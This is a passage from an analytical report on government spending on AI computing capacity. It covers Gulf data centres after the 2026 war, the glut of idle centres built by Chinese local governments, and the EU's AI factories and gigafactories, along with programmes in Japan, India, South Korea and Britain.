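
### What did the 2026 war change?

The war showed that data centres in the Gulf face a risk of military attack that a stake in Texas does not. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Stargate UAE site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

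The redesign described earlier, with smaller sites around the country, could put some buildings underground and the most sensitive military data inside mountains. Officials also want drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not establish how much these changes would add to the cost or how long they would take. G42 said work was going as planned, and people briefed on the project expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection.

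The UAE's alliance with the United States made the campus a target, but it also improved the campus's chip supply. When the Commerce Department eased its chip rules in July, it cited the UAE's role in the American operation against Iran. Saudi Arabia did not get the same status.

The funds kept investing throughout the war. MGX finished raising its $49 billion fund and went on buying shares in American companies. Drones can't damage those shares, but the US government could freeze them in a dispute. A fund that holds both American shares and Gulf data centres therefore spreads its military risk but depends more on the US government.

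### Is this ordinary business?

The case for treating Gulf compute as ordinary business is that the region has plentiful capital and cheap energy from gas and sunshine. EconoTimes reports that Peng Xiao presents AI services as a possible Emirati export. With these advantages, the country might well sell them at a profit.

Running costs make up only about a tenth of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model, so even free electricity would save less than $1 billion a year. Cheap capital can save about as much. A fund that accepts a return five percentage points below what a private investor would demand saves roughly $1 billion a year on a $38 billion site, because on average about half of that sum is still to be recovered. But if the fund could have earned the higher return elsewhere at the same risk, this saving is a subsidy from the fund to its customers, which again reflects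 the weight w.

Speed may be the best commercial argument, because delays cost data-centre owners so much. Leicht argues in the 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* that the lasting advantage of an "AI oil power" would be its ability to get chips running quickly and cheaply while other countries struggle with grids, permits and public opposition. He thinks the UAE can do this and Saudi Arabia might.

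Leicht also suggests that such a country could restrict supply to raise prices, sell capacity at a high price to states that started late, or threaten to change sides in a conflict between the United States and China. Compute cannot be stockpiled as oil can, so a cut in supply would harm buyers immediately. As a rough comparison, he notes that a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production, and he thought the UAE might reach 5% to 10% of world compute, including about two million H100-equivalents through 2026.

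The UAE is well short of that. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold about 100,000 chips. If each counts as two to two and a half H100s, that is 200,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, at most an eighth of Leicht's figure and about 1.5% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The country's other data centres would have to be very large to close the gap.

Even a bigger share would bring less power than oil did. An oil state owns its oil and can sell it to anyone. The UAE needs American permission to import its chips, and American companies will be among its largest customers. If it withheld capacity from them, it could lose its supply of new chips. The Gulf could still earn good money from data centres, but Joshi concludes that the UAE's efforts have deepened its reliance on Washington.

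### How do return-seeking funds behave?

Norway also turned oil and gas revenue into a sovereign fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, but it runs the fund to earn the highest return at an acceptable risk. The Government Pension Fund Global invests only outside Norway, and its rules limit it to 10% of the voting shares in any listed company. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies, including the large American technology firms and their chip suppliers.

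The Norwegian fund gives almost no weight to strategic benefit. If Saudi Arabia doubled its target to six gigawatts, the fund would have no reason to build anything. It also owns stakes in more competing companies than MGX does, although those stakes are small and give it little say in how hard the companies compete. If the Norwegian government wants compute for security reasons, it has to ask parliament for the money, which makes visible how much it pays for strategic benefit.

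A fund with a mandate like this can still make a bad investment. Because it follows the market, it will have more of its money in AI shares when they are expensive, and it will lose money if companies have built too much. Such a mandate also would not suit every government. Saudi Arabia uses PIF to create industries that could replace oil, which a fund that invested only abroad could not do.

Abu Dhabi has both kinds of fund. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which is much older and larger than MGX, invests mainly abroad and mainly for return. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both funds.

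## What happened when China's local governments competed to build?

China's provinces, cities and counties have competed to build AI data centres since 2022, and by mid-2026 the country had more than 500 in use. Their race started before the Gulf's, where most campuses are unfinished and the outcome isn't yet known. Unlike rival states, China's local governments answer to a central authority that can overrule them.

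### What did local officials stand to gain?

In February 2022, the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan for eight regional computing hubs that gave western cities a national policy to build under. 杨 and 何 (2022) report in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* that Qingyang, a city in Gansu province, started seven projects worth nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in six months and began laying out an industrial park of more than 11 square kilometres.

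Local officials competed to build data centres because they needed results to show their superiors if they wanted promotion, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that calls the result a local "tournament". It argues that progress towards Beijing's goal of self-reliance in computing is hard to demonstrate, whereas a data centre comes with a sum invested, a rack count and an opening ceremony. This is an interpretation, and the commentary did not study who got promoted. But President Xi Jinping has hinted at the same incentives. In July 2025 he told officials to consider their debt as well as GDP growth and the number of big projects, according to *Xi Jinping raises concerns over China’s overinvestment*.

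The Tullock contest shows why such a tournament can be expensive. Suppose two officials compete for a promotion that each values at 40 million yuan, and each one's chance of winning equals their city's share of the two cities' total spending on data centres. Each would spend 10 million yuan if they paid out of their own pockets, but 1 billion if they personally bore only 1% of the cost, perhaps through blame for the debt.

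Cities also bid for customers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for computing time. It also has a 3-billion-yuan technology fund (廉, 2026). Jiujiang, on the Yangtze, offers computing subsidies and help with electricity bills, and has already paid out more than half of a 2-billion-yuan fund (张 and 徐, 2026). Such support attracted investors who knew little about the industry, according to a second Huxiu commentary, *警惕算力泡沫* (虎嗅网, 2026).

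Much of the benefit from data centres may go outside the regions that build them. Residents of Guizhou have seen better jobs and infrastructure, but researchers think the province gains little economically from its data centres. The province keeps building them despite heavy local debt, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). In 2022, Wang Jiandong of the State Information Centre, a government research body, proposed that eastern and western cities share the resulting GDP and tax revenue, which would have let western cities recover some of the benefit they were providing to eastern companies.

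### How many centres did they build?

The available counts use different definitions, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the number of centres finished in a given year. The table draws on EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), and the first Huxiu commentary.

| Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | More than 500 | AI data centres launched; more than 150 were running by early 2025 |
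| 2024 | 458 | Tenders for AI data centre projects |
| Mid-2025 | At least 7,000 | Licensed computing centres of every kind |
| June 2026 | More than 500 | AI data centres in use, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction |

Most of the centres are probably small. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official count of just 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025. Even counties joined in, with Dong'e in Shandong province planning a 1.5 billion yuan centre.

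Reuters found 2.4 billion yuan of state investment in procurement documents for 2023, 24.7 billion for 2024 and 12.4 billion for roughly the first half of 2025. Announced sums were far larger, at more than 430 billion yuan for 128 projects in the first quarter of 2025 alone, according to the second Huxiu commentary. Companies were due to pay for some of these projects, and others may never go ahead. Local governments cancelled only 11 projects in 2023, but more than 100 cancellations followed over the next year and a half.

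### How much of the capacity was idle?

Several figures for idle capacity circulated between 2024 and 2026, and they measure different things. They appear in the Reuters report, the two Huxiu commentaries, The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024), and AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
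|---|---|---|
| Under 5% used | State Information Centre, 2024 | Ordinary processors in privately held servers, not AI chips |
| Up to 80% unused | Chinese news outlets, cited by MIT Technology Review, March 2025 | Newly built computing capacity |
| 20–30% used | Four unnamed sources, Reuters, July 2025 | Use of data centres, with no definition |
| 36.8% used | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for 2025 | Hours of chip time used, as a share of hours supplied |
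| About 30% used | Research institute of the server maker Inspur | Average use of capacity in AI data centres |
| Under 30% used | A Tencent Cloud manager, 2026 | Useful output, as a share of the chips' rated performance |

The CAICT figure is the most informative because it covers both use and supply. Customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied. But about 434,000 chips could provide 3.8 billion hours in a year. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had the equivalent of 1.16 million H100s, and the actual number of chips was much higher because most Chinese chip models are weaker than an H100. CAICT's figure may therefore leave out much of the capacity that big companies run for themselves, which is probably busier.

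Zhang Jin, the manager, calculated Tencent Cloud's figure by multiplying the average share of rated speed that chips deliver (60%) by their average load (50%). It is not a vacancy rate, because a centre that had rented out every chip could still have a figure of 30%. Fang Lei, who chairs a Chinese computing company, says most customers other than model developers rarely use more than 20% of the chip capacity they rent. In *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (王 and 杨, 2026), he compares this to hiring a car for a month and driving it for two or three days.

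Some of the buildings were nearly empty, but "70% idle" doesn't mean that 70% of them were. The first Huxiu commentary describes a western site that had filled less than 20% of a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips. CAICT's own report, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), found that use varied widely and singled out centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to improve.

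### Why did so many centres struggle?

**Imitation.** AI appears in the 2026–30 plans of 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments built without checking demand because they expected state bodies and state-owned firms to become customers. If each city counts on the same national demand, most can end up short of customers even if every plan is plausible on its own.

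**Poor siting**

*让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), an article by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, compares each region's share of AI computing capacity with market estimates of its share of demand.

| Region | Share of capacity | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

If total demand equalled total capacity and customers used only local centres, the western centres would be about a third full. 郭 blames network delays, which reach 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Such delays matter for self-driving cars, but they add only about 1% to the time a model takes to write a thousand words. For most chatbot use, distance is therefore a weak explanation. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has attracted large technology companies with cheap electricity, government support and a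 location fairly close to Beijing. Its running and planned capacity totals about 12.5 gigawatts.

Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs costly changes before it will run on others. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips have plenty of customers, 郭 writes, while most of those with lesser brands stand idle. Centres that mix brands also have trouble combining their chips for one large job. American export controls contributed to the problem by keeping local governments from buying the best chips.

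Many local governments were weak operators. They ran their centres like property developments, building a hall and waiting for tenants. AI customers increasingly want an operator to tune the system, fix faults and deliver a finished result. A city with good machines may still lack the staff to do this.

Builders had designed many centres for training models, but demand then moved towards inference, or running trained models. This should have helped some small centres, since CAICT says that a small or medium-sized centre can handle inference, while training a large foundation model takes a top-end cluster of 10,000 chips. The small centres that stayed idle must have had other problems as well, such as chips that customers avoid.

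Only the first of these causes depends directly on rivalry. A city with no competitors could still have chosen the wrong chips or hired a poor operator. But competition probably made such mistakes more common, because a city judged on how much it has built has little reason to spend another year finding customers.

### How did Beijing respond?

In early 2025 the state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), began a nationwide review. Reuters reported that the NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. New projects would need a signed agreement from a buyer of computing time and a minimum level of use, though Reuters' source did not give the thresholds. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) describes a rare public rebuke in July, when Xi asked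 whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles.

Xi's remarks about debt address the incentive behind the tournament. In the example above, raising officials' share of the cost from 1% to 2% would cut each city's spending from 1 billion yuan to 500 million.

The government also wanted to sell the spare capacity. The industry ministry worked with the three state telecoms companies on a network that would let customers rent machines anywhere in the country, and CAICT's presentation set 2028 as the target for standard connections between public centres. By September 2026 the ministry could monitor computing capacity nationwide and had approved 17 regional connection points, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The second Huxiu commentary says that about 70% of AI computing resources had joined the network. But joining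 doesn't bring in customers, and 郭 warns that efficiency drops sharply when a job runs across different makes of chip.

Network delay is less of an obstacle than it was. In June 2026 the NDRC said that delays between the hubs, and from every province to the hubs, had fallen below 20 milliseconds (中国网, *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026). A year earlier, many western centres had missed that target.

None of this stopped the building. In July 2026 Qingyang broke ground on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre. That month Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island, as Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports. The ban on small projects may even have encouraged larger ones. Beijing was also sending mixed signals: it criticised duplication, but its plan for 2030 calls for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity, 4.5 times the level of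 June 2026. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.)

### Had demand filled the centres by late 2026?

Chinese users' daily consumption of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Alibaba's chief executive said its cloud had almost no idle chips. One leading AI developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it had nearly run out of capacity, according to 中金在线's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026).

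The best centres filled up. 郭's account for 2026 shows how uneven the recovery was.

| Type of centre | Position |
|---|---|
| Nvidia or Huawei chips | Close to full, with new capacity already booked |
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of rack space filled, but servers only 25–40% used |
| Around 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% used |
| Around 1,000 chips, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% used |
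| Fewer than 500 chips | Mostly losing money |

"Close to full" must mostly mean rented rather than in use, because many of the biggest clusters have Nvidia or Huawei chips and still show low server use. The idle capacity is concentrated among local state-owned platforms and smaller commercial firms, while the state telecoms companies make money. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) also describes a shortage of advanced capacity alongside underused low-end and mid-range machines.

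It is unclear whether average national utilisation improved. 郭 in October and 中金在线 in November 2026 both gave it as 36.8%, which is CAICT's figure for 2025. Capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. If utilisation stayed the same, the amount of computing in use and the amount standing idle both grew to 2.8 times their level a year earlier.

Centres with poor chips can lack customers even when good chips are scarce. The first Huxiu commentary estimates that China's main advanced production line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Some Chinese companies have therefore rented machines in South-East Asia. The American rule of November 2026 may bring some of that demand back to China, but companies that went abroad for better chips are unlikely to want chips that local customers have turned down.

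At a conference in Shanghai that month, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a local network company, said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Another speaker, from Tencent's financial cloud business, said demand was growing three times as fast as supply (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)). Both work for companies that sell computing or network services, but the full order books at the best centres support their claims.

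### What can this tell us about rivalry between states?

Chinese cities pose no military threat to each other, yet they built far more computing capacity than customers used. This suggests that competition for industry and for the approval of superiors can be enough to cause duplicate building, at least when somebody else pays. Much of the cost fell on local financing companies that were already deep in debt.

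The comparison is weaker when it comes to promotion. Beijing tried to stop the competition, but it had also set the goal and judged the local officials competing to meet it. A head of government has no superior to impress with the number of server racks built, although voters or a ruling family might reward a large project in much the same way.

Beijing could also block projects, demand data and discipline officials, yet it took three years to begin a serious review, and building continued afterwards. Rival states have no authority above them with any of these powers. They would also find it harder to share spare computing capacity. A centre in Gansu can sell to a company in Shanghai under the same laws and in the same currency, yet many Chinese centres still failed to find buyers. A centre selling across a border might also face data rules and export controls.

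Better chips could lead to better results abroad than in China. The UAE can import advanced American chips, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to run its first gigawatt, so its campus looks more like the Chinese centres that filled up than the ones that stayed empty. A government that buys whatever chips it can get before finding an operator is taking a risk that went badly for many Chinese cities.

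## What have Europe, Japan, India, South Korea and Britain got for their money?

The European Union, Japan, India, South Korea and Britain have spent public money on AI computing in different ways. The EU buys supercomputers and gives away time on them. Japan pays part of the cost of chips for private cloud companies, and India subsidises the computing time that users rent. South Korea buys chips and has companies run them, and Britain builds national research machines.

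| | Public money | Chips | Who uses them, and at what price | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion planned for 2021–27 | About 57,000 running | Researchers, start-ups and small firms, free | Competing globally, depending less on others |
| Japan's cloud subsidies | Up to 115 billion yen ($740 million), awarded in 2024 | About 10,000 planned by the largest recipient | Cloud customers, at the companies' prices | Economic security |
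| IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | 38,000 in the pool | Researchers, start-ups and public bodies, at about 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour | Wider access |
| South Korea's chip purchases | 1.46 trillion won ($1 billion) in 2025 | About 13,000 bought | Selected researchers and firms, at a discount | Becoming one of the top three AI powers |
| Britain's AI Research Resource and Edinburgh | £225 million for the largest machine; up to £750 million for Edinburgh | About 6,500 running | Researchers and small firms, free | Keeping British research competitive |

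The EU chip count is for November 2026, and the others date from 2024 and 2025. Together these chips probably make up less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Utilisation is the hardest measure to compare, because governments mostly publish how many chips they have bought or how many hours they have awarded.

### How does the EU pool its money?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with its member countries. According to the Council of the EU, the EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running a machine in an AI factory, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. The purchase budgets in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) add up to €1.23 billion, of which the EU pays 47%.

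An AI factory is one of these supercomputers plus staff, data and training for the people who use it. EuroHPC JU has chosen 19 sites in 16 countries. Ten were still waiting for a new machine in January 2026, six were offering an older one in the meantime, and three planned to rely on large supercomputers that EuroHPC JU had already ordered.

The spending has been slow. The European Court of Auditors found that by the end of 2024 the EU had contributed 29% of its target for the 2021–27 programmes and the participating countries 5%. The 5% understates the countries' contribution because it leaves out cash they pay directly to contractors. Private members had contributed €2.8 million of a promised €900 million. The rules bar them from sharing in supercomputer purchases, so the auditors expect them to miss the target unless the rules or the target change.

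EuroHPC JU ended 2024 with a surplus of €905 million, so lack of cash was not the problem. It had filled only 25 of the 39 extra posts it was given in 2021. To pay for the first seven AI factories, it postponed or cancelled other computing projects already planned and budgeted, so some of the "new" AI money came from them. In an earlier report, the auditors criticised the EU's AI investment targets as vague and its coordination and monitoring as weak, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*.

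Progress since then has been uneven. Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's list of its machines. But EuroHPC JU did not announce its approval of a supplier for Finland's new AI machine until August 2026, 20 months after choosing the site, and it approved the tender for one of Poland's new AI machines in November.

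In the January figures, two machines, in Finland and Italy, accounted for about 85% of the 30,000 chips in operation, and their chip designs date from 2020 and 2021. Both machines are still useful for research, but few developers would choose them to train a leading model.

### What can users do with an AI factory?

*The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025) describes three main ways to get computing time. A "playground" award gives a quick trial within two working days. A "fast lane" award gives up to 50,000 chip-hours over at most three months, and applicants get an answer within four working days. Larger projects can run for up to a year, and applicants get an answer within ten working days.

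Fifty thousand chip-hours equals 23 chips running nonstop for three months, which is enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a large one. With bigger awards, the Latvian company Tilde used the Finnish and German machines to train a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Lemke and Schneider conclude that the factories suit research and medium-sized models better than commercial use. Universities and research institutes dominate most of the groups that run the factories. When a company suddenly gains customers, it needs more chips that day, and a research centre usually can't supply them as a private cloud can. Nine of the 13 factories studied list at least five industries as their focus, which is too many to specialise in.

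As of its January figures, EuroHPC JU had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. (A node is one server, often with several chips.) This shows demand for the machines but doesn't measure how much they are used, because projects may not use all their hours and host countries allocate their own share of the time separately.

### Does pooling prevent duplication?

Sharing the cost of supercomputers can lead countries to build worthwhile ones they wouldn't fund alone, but also ones that are worth less than they cost. Suppose a supercomputer costs €100 million and is worth €60 million to the country that hosts it. If it is worth another €60 million to researchers elsewhere in Europe, it should be built, but the host won't pay for it alone. If the EU pays half, the host will build it, because it pays €50 million for something worth €60 million to it, and Europe gains €20 million overall.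 But the host will also build it if it is worth only €20 million to researchers elsewhere, and Europe then loses €20 million.

Whether pooling works therefore depends on how much each machine helps people outside the host country. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025) examines the first 13 sites using data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment, job vacancies and electricity prices. Most of the sites lie outside Europe's main AI hubs, and the host regions don't cooperate much with each other. Only the Swedish and Finnish sites have electricity prices comparable to those in the United States and China.

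SwissCore's *What it takes to build AI (giga-)factories* calls the wide spread of sites "partly the result of political balancing". That is plausible, though many sites already had a supercomputer and staff who could run one, which is a practical reason to choose them. Distance also matters little to a researcher who logs in remotely. EuroHPC JU also includes countries without building in each of them, through 13 "antennas" that offer local support and remote access to a machine elsewhere.

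The case for spreading sites across the EU is weaker for bigger sites. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, accepts wide coverage for the AI factories but wants the much larger gigafactories to go where clean power is cheapest. The EU instead plans up to seven gigafactories and expects them to be in at least seven member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

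### Who will use the gigafactories?

The European Commission invited bids for the seven sites in July 2026, with a headline investment figure of €30 billion. Four sites are to have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The total, at least 600,000 chips, is a little more than a single 1.2-gigawatt campus would hold. At the $76,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures, 600,000 chips would cost about $46 billion, but €30 billion is about $34 billion, so the sites will need either cheaper chips or a bigger budget.

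Most of the public money isn't certain yet. DW (2026) reports that the EU and its members are to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. But Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states should match. The rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which governments haven't agreed on.

Eighteen of the EU's 27 member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. Six of the nine that hadn't, including Austria and the Netherlands, host AI factories. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one group of bids to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Operations should start within 18 months of selection, so no site is likely to open before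 the second half of 2028.

Under the EU's plan, the public share will be a promise to buy computing time. Unlike a construction grant, this pays for something the government can use, but it doesn't prove that anyone else wants the capacity. After a glut of data centres, China began to require a signed buyer for new ones, whereas the main guaranteed buyer in the EU's plan is the public sector. If researchers and firms don't use the computing time, taxpayers will have paid for idle chips.

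Hess argues in *A Critical Appraisal of the EU AI Compute Strategy* (2026) that the EU never settled what the gigafactories are for. In April 2025 the Commission wanted them to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Kimi K3, one of the largest open models of 2026, has 2.8 trillion. By January 2026 the legal definition had widened to cover everything from developing models to running them for users.

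Few European companies could fill such a site. Of the 36 frontier models that Hess counted, 78% came from the United States, and the only EU developer was France's Mistral, which has already announced plans for capacity elsewhere. A site could instead serve many smaller customers, but private cloud companies also compete for them, and Nvidia plans 20 AI data centres in Europe with its partners. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* cites a warning that engineers at European start-ups care more about efficiency and ease of use than about sovereignty.

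Cities and companies submitted 76 expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory when the EU planned only five. That number reflects how many places want the investment and doesn't measure customer demand for the chips. Hess suggests requiring bidders to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent from users.

The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in June 2026, would rely more on private builders. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits in special zones, and to ensure "balanced geographic deployment across Member States", according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Tripling capacity in that time means growth of 17% to 25% a year. Faster permits cost little public money, and builders who must find their own customers have good reason to avoid poor locations. But the aim of geographic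 balance could push them towards those locations if it affects where the zones go.

### What did Japan and India subsidise?

Japan's economy ministry subsidises companies that buy AI chips for domestic cloud services. In April 2024 it announced up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies, including about 50 billion for Sakura Internet, and in May it promised SoftBank up to 42 billion. The companies pay a large part of the cost themselves, own the chips and set the prices. The ministry also helps Japanese model developers pay for computing time through a separate programme, GENIAC.

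Cost sharing gives the companies a reason to check demand. If a subsidy covers half of a $100 million purchase, the company still loses money unless customers bring in at least $50 million. It won't build unless it expects that much revenue, but it may accept a project that is worth only $60 million, less than it costs. Cost sharing also gives the public less direct control. A university researcher has no right to time on Sakura's chips and has to pay the going rate or find a grant.

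Japan has other ways to protect itself. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, which makes light-sensitive coatings that every advanced chip factory needs, for $6 billion, about eight times the value of the cloud subsidies. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, doubts that the purchase was worthwhile, because Japan could already restrict exports of these coatings by law. He argues that a government should ask what a purchase would let it demand from others, a test that is also useful for data centres. A few thousand chips bought from Nvidia give Japan very little bargaining power, though they may have other uses.

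India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and set aside about 46 billion rupees of the mission's budget for computing. Private providers own most of the chips. The government signs them up, agrees prices with them and pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. The pool passed 38,000 chips in 2025, compared with an original target of 10,000.

This limits the cost of a mistake to the government, because it owes no subsidy for a chip that nobody rents, and the provider bears the loss. If every chip in the pool were rented all year at the average price, the subsidy would be about 14 billion rupees, and the computing budget would last a little over three years. In 2024–25, while the pool was still being set up, the government cut the mission's budget from about 5.5 billion rupees to 1.7 billion.

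India's pool of 38,000 chips is also shared unevenly. The start-up Sarvam was allotted 4,096 of them, more than a tenth, to build a national language model. It presented its models at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. CNAS reports that India has since added four more infrastructure programmes and now has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country.

### What did South Korea and Britain buy?

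South Korea's government bought about 13,000 advanced Nvidia chips with its 2025 supplementary budget and chose the cloud companies Naver, NHN and Kakao to install and run them. The price works out at about $80,000 per chip, close to Epoch AI's per-chip figure for a complete data centre.

Some of South Korea's state-backed computing goes to a competition to build a national AI model. Five teams started in August 2025, and the government planned to eliminate some every six months. In January 2026 it dropped two, Naver Cloud and the games company NC's AI arm. Naver's model had used components from a Chinese one, and the government ruled that it wasn't independent enough. The contest lets the government move chips away from weaker teams, which it couldn't do if it had given each team a data centre. But a team can win by beating only its Korean rivals, and CNAS finds that every national model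 built from scratch is far behind the frontier.

The government's terms put private investors off a larger project, a national AI computing centre. In 2025 South Korea twice invited companies to join it in building the centre, and nobody bid. The state had wanted a 51% stake and the right to make its partners buy that stake back. After it dropped these terms, a group led by Samsung SDS put in the only bid. The failed tenders delayed the centre but kept the government from building it without a willing partner.

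Britain changed its plans more often. In 2023 a Conservative government chose Edinburgh for an £800 million supercomputer. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved it, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a network of machines for researchers. Labour said the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building. In June 2025 the government revived the supercomputer with up to £750 million.

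The delay may, in theory, have saved money. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, £750 million in June 2025 could buy as much performance as about £1.05 billion ten months earlier. But the later rise in memory prices may have cancelled some of that gain if the government hadn't yet agreed a price. Researchers will also get the machine later than planned.

The AI Research Resource survived on a smaller scale. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. The government wants to increase the network's capacity twentyfold by 2030. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the same money will buy about seven times as much computing power in five years, so the twentyfold increase would take less than three times the spending.

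### Do these governments say that they are racing?

The EU and South Korea come closest to racing. The EU's 2025 action plan calls the gigafactories "essential for Europe to compete globally". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them three weeks after the American Stargate project, and Kyosovska and Renda treat the plan as a response to Stargate and to rising investment worldwide. South Korea aims to rank among the top three AI powers, which other countries can prevent by building more.

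Japan's subsidies fall under its economic security law, which is about secure supplies. India's government talks mainly about making computing affordable for its own start-ups and researchers. In Britain, a government-commissioned review in 2023 compared the country's supercomputers with other countries' and recommended catching up. Yet a year later the government cancelled its biggest machine to save money, while Germany was building JUPITER. Britain probably didn't feel it had to match its rivals, or it would have cut something else.

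### Is there unmet demand for public compute?

A waiting list for free computing doesn't show that a government should buy more. Suppose a public cluster has 100 chips, each hour on a chip costs €3 to provide, and researchers pay nothing. They request enough time to fill 250 chips, but the work they value at €3 an hour or more would fill only 80, so the cluster is 20 chips too large despite its long queue.

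But research often benefits other people. If each hour is worth another €1 to them, the work only needs to be worth €2 an hour to the researcher. If requests for 120 chips meet this lower standard, the cluster is 20 chips too small. The queue can be the same length in both cases, so a government also needs to know what applicants would do with the time.

Charging for public computing helps show which users need it. An Indian start-up that pays 60% of the cost of its chips probably has a use for them, whereas a European one that gets them free may only be curious. But high prices would exclude the people public computing is meant for, such as university researchers whose results others can use. The 2026 shortage makes things worse for these researchers, because they have to compete for private capacity with companies that have far more money.

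The projects researchers run when they get access to a large public machine may be the best evidence of unmet need. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, universities trained Apertus, an open language model, on a public supercomputer with 10,752 chips. Training took more than 10 million chip-hours, the equivalent of about 39 days on the whole machine. A fast-lane award from an AI factory would cover half a percent of that. Apertus is much less capable than the best models, but CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and that it does this better than one of Meta's models.

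### Small scattered clusters, or useful shared machines?

A critic would point out that all the AI factories together have fewer chips than one of the three larger gigafactories would have, and less than a third as many as the 200,000 at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Those chips are also split among 19 sites. The critic would add that pooling at this scale will not produce a frontier model, and that late deliveries mean some machines will be outdated soon after they start running. China's experience suggests that small clusters run by public bodies are the most likely to stand idle.

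The comparison with Colossus matters only if these governments are trying to build frontier models. A biologist who needs 50 chips for a month gains nothing from having 200,000 in one place. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use chips that researchers want, their operators have run supercomputers for years, and users don't need to be nearby. Most of China's empty centres, by contrast, had unpopular chips or inexperienced operators.

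On this evidence the modest programmes look like reasonable purchases, though better utilisation figures could change that judgement for individual sites. The gigafactories are harder to defend on the same grounds. They are larger than university researchers need, and they would split capacity across seven sites when a frontier developer might want it in one place. Europe's only frontier developer has also made plans elsewhere. The EU will pick the winners in early 2027 and has until then to find out who would rent 600,000 chips.

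## How can a race be told apart from ordinary investment?

Two rival states can expand their compute in the same year without reacting to each other. Both may instead be responding to better AI models, a new generation of chips, or a change in US export rules. Military spending is just as ambiguous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and counter-drone defences as drones proved decisive in Ukraine. Two rivals that both did this may have been reacting to each other or to the war.

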